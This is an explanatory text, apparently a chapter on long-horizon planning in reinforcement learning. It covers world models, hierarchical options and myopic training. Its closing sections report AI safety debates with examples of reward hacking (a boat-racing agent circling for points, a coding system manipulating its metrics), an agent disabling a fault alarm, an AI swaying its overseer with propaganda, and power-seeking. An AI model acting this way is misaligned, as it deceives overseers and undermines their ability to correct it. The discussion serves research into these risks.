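Search starts from scratch at every decision. A builder can instead plan in advance by using reinforcement learning to train a policy inside the world model, on the results it predicts. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as moving the computation for planning into the training phase. After training, the agent needs only one pass through the policy to choose each action.

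The Dreamer agents work like this, and Minecraft has been one of their main tests. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, stone and iron and make a series of tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human examples, but it needed up to 100 million steps in the real game.

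Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which found diamonds without touching the game during training. They trained it in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

- The world model learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions.
- The same network then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron.
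- Finally, the policy practised inside the world model. A value function, trained by TD learning, estimated the rewards that would come after each imagined stretch of play.

The team then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent that the team built on Google's Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model helped most with the hardest steps, and the agent also reached each step sooner.

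Dreamer 4's effective planning horizon, however, is only about 17 seconds, far short of 20 minutes. Its discount factor γ is 0.997, which gives a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or about 333 steps, and it takes 20 steps per second. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its size. People supplied the long-range plan, a fixed list of tasks that the agent followed one at a time from wood to diamonds during the test. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn, inside a simulator, skills that last several seconds.

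The main weakness is that the policy can only be as good as the simulator it practises in. Dreamer 4's world model let a human player complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, compared with 5 for the best earlier Minecraft model. But its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that errors compound along the paths the policy chooses. As the policy improves, it also reaches situations that the original recordings don't cover. One remedy is to keep retraining the world model on the new policy's behaviour. Hafner and colleagues instead penalised the policy for departing too far from the human players' behaviour.

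### Asking for actions that precede an outcome

A builder can also skip both search and practice by training a sequence model on records of situations, actions and final results. The user then specifies a result, and the model, called an *outcome-conditioned policy*, produces the actions that usually came before it. The best-known early example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues published in 2021. They labelled each step of the recorded runs with the return that followed it. They then gave the model a high target return and had it generate the actions, much as a language model continues a text.

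If the model were trained on records of whole contracts, a user could ask for a total of 12 and the model would produce an overhaul. It learns by ordinary prediction of the next item in a sequence, and each action takes one pass. But the records have to contain good long-range results. If they cover only single weeks, no record contains a total of 12, and a request for the best available result, 4 in the first week, produces the quick fix. TD learning can join fragments into a four-week forecast, but a sequence model that has only learned to match actions with recorded totals has no step for joining them.

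The method can also mistake luck for skill. The model estimates how often an action came before an outcome:

P(a | o, s) ∝ P(o | s, a) × P(a | s)

The last term is how often people in the records took the action, regardless of how good it is. Suppose some contractors ignored the fault. In one case out of ten it went away and they earned 13. In the other nine they earned 3, for an average of 4. If a user asks for 13, the model will recommend ignoring the fault, because nothing else led to 13. A planner that compares averages would choose the overhaul, which reliably earns 12.

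### Predicting situations or only returns

Researchers call a method *model-based* if it predicts future situations and *model-free* if it predicts only returns or learns a policy directly. Taking the action with the highest Q is model-free. Model-predictive control, practice inside a world model, and tree search are model-based, whether the program in tree search knows the rules or learns them. Researchers usually count the Decision Transformer as model-free, although it learns from whole sequences of situations.

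The boundary is less clear in MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 as a successor to AlphaZero. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that MuZero combined search with a learned model, whereas AlphaZero planned with the known rules of a game. MuZero's network turned the current position into a set of internal numbers and updated them for each move it considered. DeepMind trained the network to predict the reward, the value and the likely best moves from these numbers, because the search needed those three things. The numbers didn't have to reproduce the board or the screen.

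MuZero therefore predicted what came next, like a model-based method, while keeping only what mattered for return, as model-free methods do. This avoids using capacity on irrelevant detail, such as the background of a video game. But the model, like a value function, may be hard to reuse for a new goal.

Zhang and colleagues tested a newer alternative that needs no training on the task. They gave a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra) the source code of a simulated environment and had it write a program to choose actions. In tests that included StarCraft battles and grid puzzles, these programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience. Some worked well without any trial runs, and the finished programs ran without the language model. However, the method requires readable code for the environment, which nobody has for a client's business.

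### Web agents that simulate a click

Tree search is hard to use on real websites because an agent can't always undo actions such as placing an order or changing an account's privacy settings. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with WebDreamer. Before the agent acts, a language model (GPT-4o in the main version) suggests several actions and briefly describes how each would change the page. The model then scores each prediction as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and the agent takes the action with the highest average score. This is model-predictive control with sentences in place of physical states. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), several other web agents follow the same pattern.

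WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, and from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks across live sites. Scoring the actions without simulating them brought only a small gain. A tree search that actually clicked through the pages reached 26.2% on VisualWebArena, but it took 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with 3 to 4 for WebDreamer, and it had to reset the site to undo its actions.

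Simulating one step ahead worked best. At two or three steps, the language model tended to generate helpful next actions that wouldn't have been available on the page, so every plan looked promising and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses that problem when training the world model. Most web models learn to reproduce the next page, but nearly all of that page is the same whichever button the agent presses. The researchers instead rewarded their model when a separate judge could use its prediction to tell the real next page from the page another action would have produced. The judge was right 80.8% of the time using this model's predictions, and 47.8% of the time using those of a model trained on the same data to reproduce pages. Guessing would give 50%.

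They then tested the new model on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of them by acting directly, 21.8% when it first ranked five possible actions, and 28.5% when it also saw the predicted results. More than half of the improvement came from considering several actions, and the simulation added the rest, about 11 tasks. The base model matters far more, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72.7% of the same tasks without simulation in another team's tests.

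In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how far ahead a forecast should reach. They trained a smaller model to advise Claude Sonnet 4.5 before each action and compared three forecast lengths on WebArena-Lite and ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments.

| What the advice forecasts | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
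|---|---|---|
| No advice | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| The next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| The whole rest of the task | 65.6% | 71.1% |

On ScienceWorld, the longer forecasts clearly helped more than single-step ones. The small differences on WebArena-Lite could be due to chance, since scores there varied by up to about two points between repeated runs.

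The agent mostly changed its decision when the advice warned of a failure. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a version of the advisor that gives advice only when it predicts a failure. With this advisor, the agent reached 71.4% on ScienceWorld and 75.0% on WebArena-Lite. Further training, which rewarded the advisor whenever the agent succeeded, raised these scores to 78.9% and 80.4%. The quality of advice evidently depends on how the agent responds to it as well as on whether the prediction is correct.

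Even perfect forecasts may not help an agent that uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let language models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment, on tasks such as pushing boxes and moving objects with a robot arm. Outside the GPT-5 family, most models did worse on average with the copy than without it. Some hardly ever used it, and others misread the results or failed to act on them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

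Training can also teach this skill directly. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trained a single model both to predict outcomes and to choose actions, in mazes, box-pushing puzzles and two other environments. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to plan with its own predictions. Afterward, the model looked ahead only when it needed to and compared alternatives more often at the critical decisions.

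## Reaching further with subgoals and multi-step skills

Dreamer 4 looks only about 17 seconds ahead, and people had to give it the list of tasks that leads from wood to diamonds. With *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, an agent can make that kind of list itself. A high-level policy decides what to do over the next stretch of time, and a low-level policy picks the individual actions. If a task takes 1,000 steps and each stretch lasts 100, the high level makes ten decisions and the low level never has to look more than 100 steps ahead, so both levels have short-horizon problems.

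### Options and option models

The standard building block is the *option*, a behaviour lasting many steps that a planner can treat as one action. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced it in 1999. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an option by three parts:

- The *initiation set* contains the states in which the option may start.
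- The option's policy picks the actions while the option runs.
- The *termination function* gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

For the contractor, the overhaul could be an option that can start whenever the client allows a shutdown. Its policy chooses each command and test, and it stops when the new system passes its checks.

To plan with options, the agent needs an *option model*, which predicts the reward an option will collect and the state in which it will stop. If option o starts in state s and lasts τ steps, where τ can vary, the two parts are

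R(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)R_τ]

P(s′ | s, o) = Σ γ^k × Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps)

The first is the expected discounted reward until the option stops, where E denotes the average over possible outcomes. The second is the probability of stopping in s′, with later stops given less weight, and it sums over all possible durations k. The planner then scores the option as R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o)V(s′), where the sum is over the states s′ in which the option might stop.

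Suppose an option always lasts 100 steps and earns 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. Its expected discounted reward is 63.4. The discounted probabilities of its end states add up to 0.366 instead of 1, because a reward 100 steps away counts for only 36.6% as much as an immediate one. If the option stops in a state worth 50, its total value is 63.4 + 0.366 × 50, or 81.7. The planner computes this without simulating the individual steps.

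### Ten predictions instead of a thousand

To predict 1,000 steps, a one-step model has to run 1,000 times, while a planner with 100-step options needs only ten predictions. Options also shrink the search. With ten choices at each decision, there are 10^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 actions, but only ten billion sequences of ten options. *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills* (Gürtler and Martius, 2025) calculates that skills lasting K steps reduce the computation needed for model-predictive control by a factor of K², since each plan is K times shorter and the agent replans K times less often.

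Making fewer predictions also reduces how much error can accumulate. If errors add up, a one-step error of 0.01 can grow to 10 over 1,000 steps. Ten option predictions covering the same steps, each with an error of 0.05, can be off by at most 0.5 in total. The option model still has to be reasonably accurate, because the advantage disappears if its error per prediction is 100 times the one-step error.

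A skill's outcome is often predictable because the skill reacts to what happens. If a walking robot follows a fixed list of 100 motor commands, one early slip changes everything after it. If it instead runs a skill for walking to the door, the skill's policy corrects the slip and the robot still ends up near the door. Gürtler and Martius point out that predicting many steps ahead at once isn't enough, because an unstable system remains unpredictable unless something corrects it.

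Some error remains, since the ten predictions still build on one another and a skill can fail in ways its model doesn't predict. The option model also has fewer training examples. A record of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 examples for a one-step model but only ten complete runs of a 100-step option. If the skill is still being trained, the older runs also show behaviour it no longer produces.

### Managers and workers

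In a *manager–worker* scheme, the high level, or manager, writes its own instructions instead of choosing from a fixed set of options. It sets a *subgoal*, usually a state to reach, and the worker receives a reward for reaching it, regardless of the reward for the overall task. During the overhaul week, when the client pays nothing, the manager could set the subgoal of moving all orders to a new database by Friday, which would give the worker feedback within days. But the worker would be rewarded even if moving the orders turned out to be a bad idea, so the manager has to choose subgoals that lead to the distant result.

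The manager also needs a good way to describe subgoals. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026) shows that these descriptions can contain too much or too little information. The method SHARSA uses complete states, so "two metres forward" is a different subgoal at every place in a maze. HIQL, another method, compresses subgoals using a value function, so it can give the same description to two equally distant targets even if the worker has to turn left for one and right for the other.

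Wibault and colleagues trained the description with value functions from both levels, so that it keeps the differences that matter to the worker and tends to drop the rest. They trained the method only on recorded data and tested it on 11 simulated tasks involving mazes, blocks and puzzles, where it succeeded in 54% of attempts on average. The next best hierarchical method reached 49%, and two *flat* methods, which have no hierarchy, reached 32% and 29%. HIQL reached only 20%, so a hierarchy with poor subgoals can be worse than none. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, the new method scored 90% and the flat methods 0% and 1%. On the smallest puzzle, though, a flat method scored 100% and the new one 72%.

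Like outcome-conditioned policies, these methods can treat a lucky result as one that the behaviour reliably produces, because they label each recorded stretch of behaviour with the state it happened to reach.

### Planning over skills

Gürtler and Martius trained skills to be predictable, using a world model that forecasts where each skill will end. A skill earns more reward the more closely its endpoint matches its own forecast and the less it matches the forecasts for other skills. The skills therefore learn to end in different places, and the planner can predict where each will lead.

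They tested the agent, SPlaTES, on a simulated robot arm and a four-legged robot in mazes, with plans that covered whole episodes of up to 1,400 steps. When the arm had to lift a block over a barrier, SPlaTES quickly learned to do so, while a strong flat agent that combined short plans with a value function got stuck pushing the block against the barrier's base. In the mazes, only SPlaTES could reliably move away from the goal for a long time to get around a wall.

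Gürtler and Martius then trained a flat agent on the experience SPlaTES had collected. It performed almost perfectly on the barrier task, but in the largest maze it became short-sighted again, even though its data included successful routes. This suggests that better exploration was only part of SPlaTES's advantage, and that planning over skills also captured long-range effects that ordinary TD learning missed. However, SPlaTES needs rewards that reflect progress throughout the task, such as the distance to the goal.

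*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) starts from policies that others could have trained for any purpose. Its model predicts where the agent will be after following a policy for a jump of random length. The jump ends at each step with probability 1 − β, so it lasts 1/(1 − β) steps on average, or 100 steps for β = 0.99.

The random length lets the model learn long jumps from single recorded steps. With probability 1 − β, the jump ends at the next state. Otherwise it continues, and the rest is another jump from that state. The model can therefore use its own forecast from the next state as a training target, as in TD learning.

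The agent plans by sampling hundreds of sequences of intermediate targets, predicting the jumps in each, and starting on the best sequence. It replans later. It needs no training on the new task. The table gives its success rates at moving blocks with a simulated robot arm, next to those of two manager–worker methods.

| | 1 block | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 15% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
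| SHARSA | 70% | 60% | 50% | 9% |
| Planning with jumps | 97% | 77% | 83% | 67% |

On long tasks, planning with jumps raised success rates by 201% on average over planning with a one-step model, roughly tripling them. It also beat choosing a single policy for the rest of the task by 89%. One imitation policy that never succeeded on its own with four blocks reached a 76% success rate with the planner. But planning can't make up for skills that are too weak. In the largest maze, three of the five policy types still succeeded in no more than 3% of attempts.

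An extra training objective cut the prediction error for long jumps by as much as 28% in that maze, but raised planning success by only about 5% on average across tasks. The planner mostly used jumps of 50 to 100 steps, for which the simpler model already ranked the plans correctly.

### Where the skills come from

The designer or the agent has to decide which skills are worth learning. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a good set of options can take more data and computing than solving the task directly. Searching for options is worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse them on many tasks or draw on existing knowledge.

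*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested hierarchy at large scale on NetHack, a dungeon game in which successful runs often last 10,000 to 100,000 steps. One option received rewards for raising the game score and another for regaining health. A controller, rewarded only for score, chose which option to run and for how long. Training for 30 billion steps took about two weeks. At 1,200 steps per second, the fastest earlier hierarchical method in the paper's comparison would have needed more than nine months.

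The comparisons separate the effect of hierarchy from that of the additional rewards. A flat agent trained on score, a flat agent trained on score and health, and a hierarchical agent trained only on score all did about equally well. The agent with both hierarchy and separate option rewards clearly beat them. A smaller game, in which the player has to fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple to heal, shows why. Retreating to heal earns nothing at the time. The other agents levelled off at about five kills, while the full system kept improving.

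People who knew the game supplied the health reward. In two small games, the system instead learned option rewards automatically, by rewarding options for visiting different states. This version learned more slowly but reached a similar level. Flat agents solved several standard mazes with enough training, so hierarchy was unnecessary there. In a new G-shaped maze that required a long detour, the hierarchical agent succeeded about 70% of the time and the others never did.

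*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, which uses a language model to write short programs that predict which goals an option will have achieved when it stops. If the agent has no good way to reach a new goal, the language model suggests starting with a goal the agent can already reach. On a block-stacking task and three Atari games with distant rewards, AgentOWL learned more skills than the baselines, although flat methods were sometimes ahead early in training.

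It could also recombine its skills. When the agent started from an unfamiliar point in the game Private Eye, its success rates on three goals it had already mastered were only 2%, 1% and 26%. With one new option, for getting back to the usual start, it reached all three every time. In a block-stacking test, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts on a layout it had never seen, compared with 73 for a flat agent.

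AgentOWL still needs someone to supply the goals, roughly in order of difficulty. It also receives each scene as a list of objects instead of an image. Its training compute grows with the number of goals, which the team assumes to be below 100.

### The cost of commitment

An agent that runs every option to its end can't respond when circumstances change partway through. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) divide the resulting loss into one part from how the agent acts and another from what it was trained to expect. They illustrate both in a small grid where the agent loses 1 point per step.

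| | Runs each option to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to run options to their end | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the conventionally trained agent reconsider at every step saves one point, and training it to act that way saves three more. A policy trained to reconsider at every step does worst when it can't (bottom-left figure), so the training has to match how the agent will be used.

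The gains from choosing new subgoals at every step vary a lot between tasks. In a randomised task for a simulated four-legged robot, this raised success from 49.1% to 72.1% without retraining. In three other tasks, it added only two or three percentage points. Wibault and colleagues found a larger effect on a two-block task, where success fell from 70% to 14% when the agent kept each subgoal for 13 steps instead of one.

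Commitment is still useful during training, because it takes the agent to places it would rarely reach by choosing each action separately. Liu and Jing found that agents which reconsidered at every step from the beginning learned poorly. A builder with enough computing power can therefore have the agent commit while it explores and reconsider often once it is in use. Liu and Jing also proved that reconsidering won't hurt if there are two levels and the high-level policy is optimal for the way it was trained. Reconsidering can hurt in deeper hierarchies, because the lower levels may be optimising different rewards.

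Reconsidering doesn't help if none of the agent's skills can produce the right behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent with a rigid door-opening skill may never get through, while one that controls each movement could learn how. In principle, some flat policy can always do at least as well as a hierarchical one, but hierarchy helps because that flat policy may be too hard to find.

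### Two blueprints for general agents

Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have each proposed a design for general AI in which the agent plans at several timescales.

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a world model that predicts compressed descriptions of future observations, as V-JEPA 2 does, but at several levels. The lowest level predicts the near future in detail, and each higher level predicts further ahead in less detail. LeCun gives the example of a driver, who can predict the car's exact path for only a few seconds but can still estimate when it will arrive.

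The top level searches for a sequence of abstract states with a low predicted cost. These states become targets for the level below, and so on down to movements. This resembles a manager–worker scheme, except that each level searches for a plan instead of following a learned policy. The designers fix part of the cost, which skeptics consider a weak guarantee of good behaviour, and a trained critic predicts future cost. The V-JEPA 2 robot planner had only one level, and people supplied the intermediate goal images that a higher level would have to produce.

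Sutton's design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists five steps that the agent keeps repeating:

1. Create a new feature, meaning some property of the situation.
2. Set the subproblem of bringing that feature about.
3. Learn an option that solves it.
4. Learn a model of the option.
5. Plan with the model.

An agent that maintains a shop's systems might form the feature "there is a recent backup", learn how to make a backup, learn how long that takes and what it disrupts, and then include backups in its plans. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every component keeps learning during use, and each learned weight has its own adjustable learning rate. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Richard Sutton argued that the world is too big for designers to provide the abstractions in advance, so agents have to discover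 them as they go. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on learning from experience.

The recent experiments support the later steps of OaK much better than the first two. SPlaTES and AgentOWL both learn options, model them and plan with the models. But AgentOWL works from a list of goals, and the most useful option reward in the NetHack experiments came from people. An agent that keeps inventing useful subproblems over a long period of operation would be a much larger advance.

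### Language models as planners and workers

Language models make a hierarchy easier to build, because a subgoal can be an ordinary sentence and the model already has many of the skills. *Plan-and-Act*, a web agent described in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), uses one model, the planner, to break the task into subgoals and another to carry them out, and it revises its plan as it goes. *HiPER* (2026) uses a single model for both roles and trains it with reinforcement learning to choose subgoals as well as carry them out.

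Language models are suited to short assignments because they become less reliable in long interactions. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites Laban and colleagues' finding that models lose 39% of their performance when a task is spread over several conversation turns, mostly because they become erratic.

Dividing a task into subtasks makes it more likely to succeed when the agent can check each subtask and retry it if it fails. At a 1% risk of failure per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 37%, and grouping the steps into ten subtasks doesn't change that by itself. But a ten-step subtask succeeds about 90% of the time on the first attempt and 99% with one retry, which raises the chance of completing all ten to about 91%. This assumes that the checker detects every failure, that the second attempt is independent of the first, and that the agent can undo the damage. If the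 agent sends an order to the wrong customer, for example, it might not be able to retry.

Subgoals can also keep irrelevant material out of a model's context. *To Align Long, Plan Short* reports that Hu and colleagues had an agent state a subgoal before acting, then removed the details of completed subgoals from its context. This doubled the agent's success rate on long tasks. A single model did all the work, so the gain came from organising it better.

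The pitfall advisor described earlier allows a more direct comparison between using two models and using one. Its forecasts up to the next subgoal added 12 percentage points on ScienceWorld but hardly anything on WebArena-Lite, so adding a second model doesn't guarantee a large improvement, particularly when the first already handles most of the task.

Builders also have to decide which model should be the stronger one. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) divides a web agent into a planner, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager, and concludes that the planner should get most of the capacity. A smaller model can then do most of the clicking without being given the overall goal.

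## Rewarding a short-horizon learner with predicted long-term results

In a manager–worker scheme, the worker's reward covers only the next stretch of the task, but the manager picks each subgoal for its long-term result. In the extreme case, the learner maximizes only its next reward, and the builder makes that reward a forecast of everything that will follow from the action. If the forecast is right, this learner chooses the same actions as one that plans for the whole task.

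### Putting the future into one reward

The optimal value function, Q∗(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and making the best possible choices afterwards. It satisfies

Q∗(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, s′. The best long-run policy takes the action with the highest Q∗ in every state.

Suppose a second learner receives a different reward, M(s, a), as soon as it acts, and has a discount factor of 0. Its return is M(s, a), so its best policy is to take the action with the highest M in every state. If M equals Q∗, the two learners have the same best policy. Q∗ still uses the original γ, so M predicts long-term results even though the second learner maximizes only its immediate reward.

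With one-week episodes, the contractor learned the quick fix. Suppose the client instead pays the forecast four-week total at once, which is 7 for the quick fix and 12 for the overhaul. The same one-week learner now chooses the overhaul, although nothing that happens after week 1 affects its training.

The learner's own discount factor has to be 0, because otherwise the learner would count future rewards twice. Suppose an agent can either take a prize worth 10, which ends the task, or wait a step and choose again. With γ = 0.9, Q∗ is 10 for taking the prize and 9 for waiting, so a myopic learner rewarded with these values takes the prize. If the learner instead had a discount factor of 0.9, it would wait forever, because receiving 9 at every step gives a discounted total of 9/(1 − 0.9), or 90.

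The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the conversion also works in reverse. Any function M(s, a) that scores actions on the spot is the optimal value function of a long-horizon learner with the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

This is the equation for Q∗ rearranged, with M in place of Q∗. In the contractor example, with γ = 1, a patched system is worth 3 from week 2 onward and an overhauled one is worth 12. The formula gives 7 − 3 = 4 for the quick fix and 12 − 12 = 0 for the overhaul. These are the client's original payments for week 1.

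Rewarding an agent soon after it acts therefore doesn't by itself make its behaviour short-sighted, because the rewards can be based on predicted long-term results. Anyone judging how far-sighted such a system is has to know how its developers calculated the rewards, as well as how soon they gave them.

### Forecasts that assume the wrong future

Q∗ is hard to calculate because it assumes perfect choices from the next step on. An overseer estimating an action's value may instead imagine taking the later steps themselves. Suppose the overseer is bad at maintaining overhauled systems and would earn only 2 a week after an overhaul. The forecast for the overhaul is then 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, against 7 for the quick fix. The learner chooses the quick fix, even if it could have earned 12 by overhauling the system and maintaining it well.

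The overseer in this example has calculated the return from taking one action and then following the overseer's own policy. A learner that always picks the best action by this measure will do at least as well as the overseer would, but it may fall short of the best policy. One remedy, called *policy iteration*, is to update the forecasts to match the learner's current policy, train the learner again, and repeat. If the learner gets some practice on overhauled systems, it will learn to maintain them, the forecast for the overhaul will rise to 12, and the learner will switch to overhauling. With exact forecasts and a finite number of states and actions, policy iteration ends at the best policy.

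An overseer may have reasons not to update the forecasts. As long as the forecasts assume that the overseer will choose the later actions, the learner gets no credit for starting a plan that only it could finish. This rules out some good plans, but also harmful ones that the overseer wouldn't understand. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, deliberately uses this effect.

Forecasts can also be inaccurate. If each one is within ε of Q∗, the learner's choice can be up to 2ε worse than the best action, because the forecast may be ε too high for the chosen action and ε too low for the best one. The contractor's two options differ by 5, so errors below 2.5 can't change the decision. Over a long task, the losses can total as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

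The learner's rewards don't reveal these errors, because it receives 12 for the overhaul whether the client later pays 12 or goes bankrupt in week 2. Someone has to compare the forecasts with the results and retrain the predictor.

### Reward shaping

Builders can also add a forecast to the real reward instead of replacing it. This is called *reward shaping*, and it usually serves to give a learner earlier feedback. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. They gave each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and changed the reward to

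r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A learned value function is a good choice of potential. If it equals the optimal value of every state, the shaped reward is, on average, Q∗(s, a) minus the value of the best action in that state. The best action then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a myopic learner has all the information it needs to choose the best action.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for a long-horizon learner because the potentials cancel. Shaping adds a state's potential to the reward when the agent reaches that state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain, and these don't depend on the agent's choices if the last state always has a potential of 0.

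The table shows the effect on the contractor. The potential is 12 at the start and 3 for a patched system. An overhauled system has a potential of 12 under the accurate forecast and 6 under the poor one.

| | Week 1, accurate forecast | Week 1, poor forecast | All four weeks, either forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 4 + 3 − 12 = −5 | 4 + 3 − 12 = −5 | −5 |
| Overhaul | 0 + 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 + 6 − 12 = −6 | 0 |

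With the poor forecast, the one-week learner picks the quick fix, but the four-week learner still picks the overhaul because the real payments in later weeks make up for the low forecast. A bad forecast may therefore slow down a learner that sees the real results, but a myopic learner must rely on the forecast for anything later. Shaping also corrects the agent that waited forever for its prize, because it now loses 1 point for each step it waits.

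### Who should do the forecasting?

Ngo used the equivalence to argue against training AI systems myopically, which some safety researchers favoured as a way to prevent dangerous long-term plans. Training an agent myopically with Q∗ as its reward favours much the same thinking as conventional training. If planning helps a conventionally trained agent reach rewarding states, it should also help the myopic agent work out which actions have a high Q∗.

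Ngo also argued that myopic training is harder to supervise than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which people only have to recognise a good outcome and the learner works out which actions led to it. DeepMind could train its Go program AlphaGo with a rule that determined who had won. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had first needed to understand the merits of each move. Judges can also assess a speech better once they have seen the audience react. An overseer could wait until an attempt is over and then score each action separately, which Ngo calls "semi-myopia", but this gives the agent time to influence the overseer.

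Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that someone has to forecast anyway, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. Ngo accepts this for plans that take years or decades. For Shah, the important question is who makes the forecast. If people write a simple reward function and leave the forecasting to the agent, a small mistake in the function can give a disastrous action the highest reward. Shah thinks small mistakes in an overseer's approval are much less likely to have this effect. An agent in one boat-racing game, for example, learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each move wouldn't have approved of the circling.

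Ngo answered that useful approval has to depend on consequences. An overseer who approves of actions because they should lead to more berries will also approve of gaining the tools and influence to get more berries. If the overseer would object to a takeover, a reward function could penalise one too. Shah agreed that this was possible in principle, but thought that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards.

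To see the disagreement, suppose the contractor could also disable the alarm that reports faults, and so earn 4 every week while the system decays. A value function trained on the payments would score this at 16, above the overhaul's 12. An overseer who understood the action would score it at 0. The equivalence guarantees that some reward function would penalize the action as the overseer does, but someone still has to think of that penalty and write it down. The equivalence shows that two complete sets of scores can produce the same behaviour, but not which set people are more likely to get right.

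Direct approval has its own weakness, which Ngo illustrates with an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the book contains persuasive propaganda for AI, an accurate prediction will contain it too, and may lead the overseer to score the first paragraph higher. A vaguer prediction would be safer but less useful. For example, an overseer who can't foresee which nuts and bolts a rocket will need months later can't reward an agent for making them now.

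Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, doubted that approval would lead to power-seeking so easily, because many separate judgments would all have to favour the same dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the judgments aren't really separate if the overseer bases each one on the same forecast. His reply seems right for a learned predictor, which can repeat one error at every step, but less so for a person who considers each action afresh and may object at any point.

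Shah sees little or no advantage in myopic training if the agent is more capable than the overseer. But Shah expects that the overseer could be more capable, for example if it is a slow combination of people and AI systems and the agent is a faster system that learns from it.

### What short-term training can teach by itself

In their sixth claim, Barak and Edelman hold that a long-term goal will emerge reliably from training on a short-term objective only if the two are correlated or causally related. They imagine an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future code. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward today to earn easy rewards afterwards. But they argue that training wouldn't teach it to do this, because each task is rewarded separately.

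They give a similar example in which a language model could make its own text easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would be very unlikely, but after about ten, the next one would be almost certain. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because it learned to predict human text one token at a time and wasn't rewarded for making later tokens easier to predict.

The argument assumes that the learning algorithm keeps the tasks separate. In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, some Q-learning agents learned to give points to the next day's agent, although each day was supposed to be a separate episode.

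Rewarding a learner based on forecasts of long-term results creates the correlation between those results and reward that the claim requires. For example, if the reward is predicted four-week income, it is correlated by design with actual four-week income. The claim is therefore compatible with the contractor example, but it is reassuring only about systems whose developers haven't built predicted long-term results into the reward.

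Developers might also lengthen a system's training horizon without meaning to. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay imagined a company that trains a coding system on quick measurements of how well its code works. The system learns to manipulate the measurements, and when the company finds out, it penalises the actions responsible. If the company takes a month to notice, the system now gets feedback about consequences a month away.

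Barak expected companies to avoid elaborate strategies and ask for simple, measurable gains. An engineer, human or AI, would have to say something like "this code will reduce the website's delay by so much". The commenter compared this to having laypeople supervise senior engineers who are building Amazon but care only about looking good that day. Checking a claim about delay is easy enough, but the supervisors might not know which measurements to ask for.

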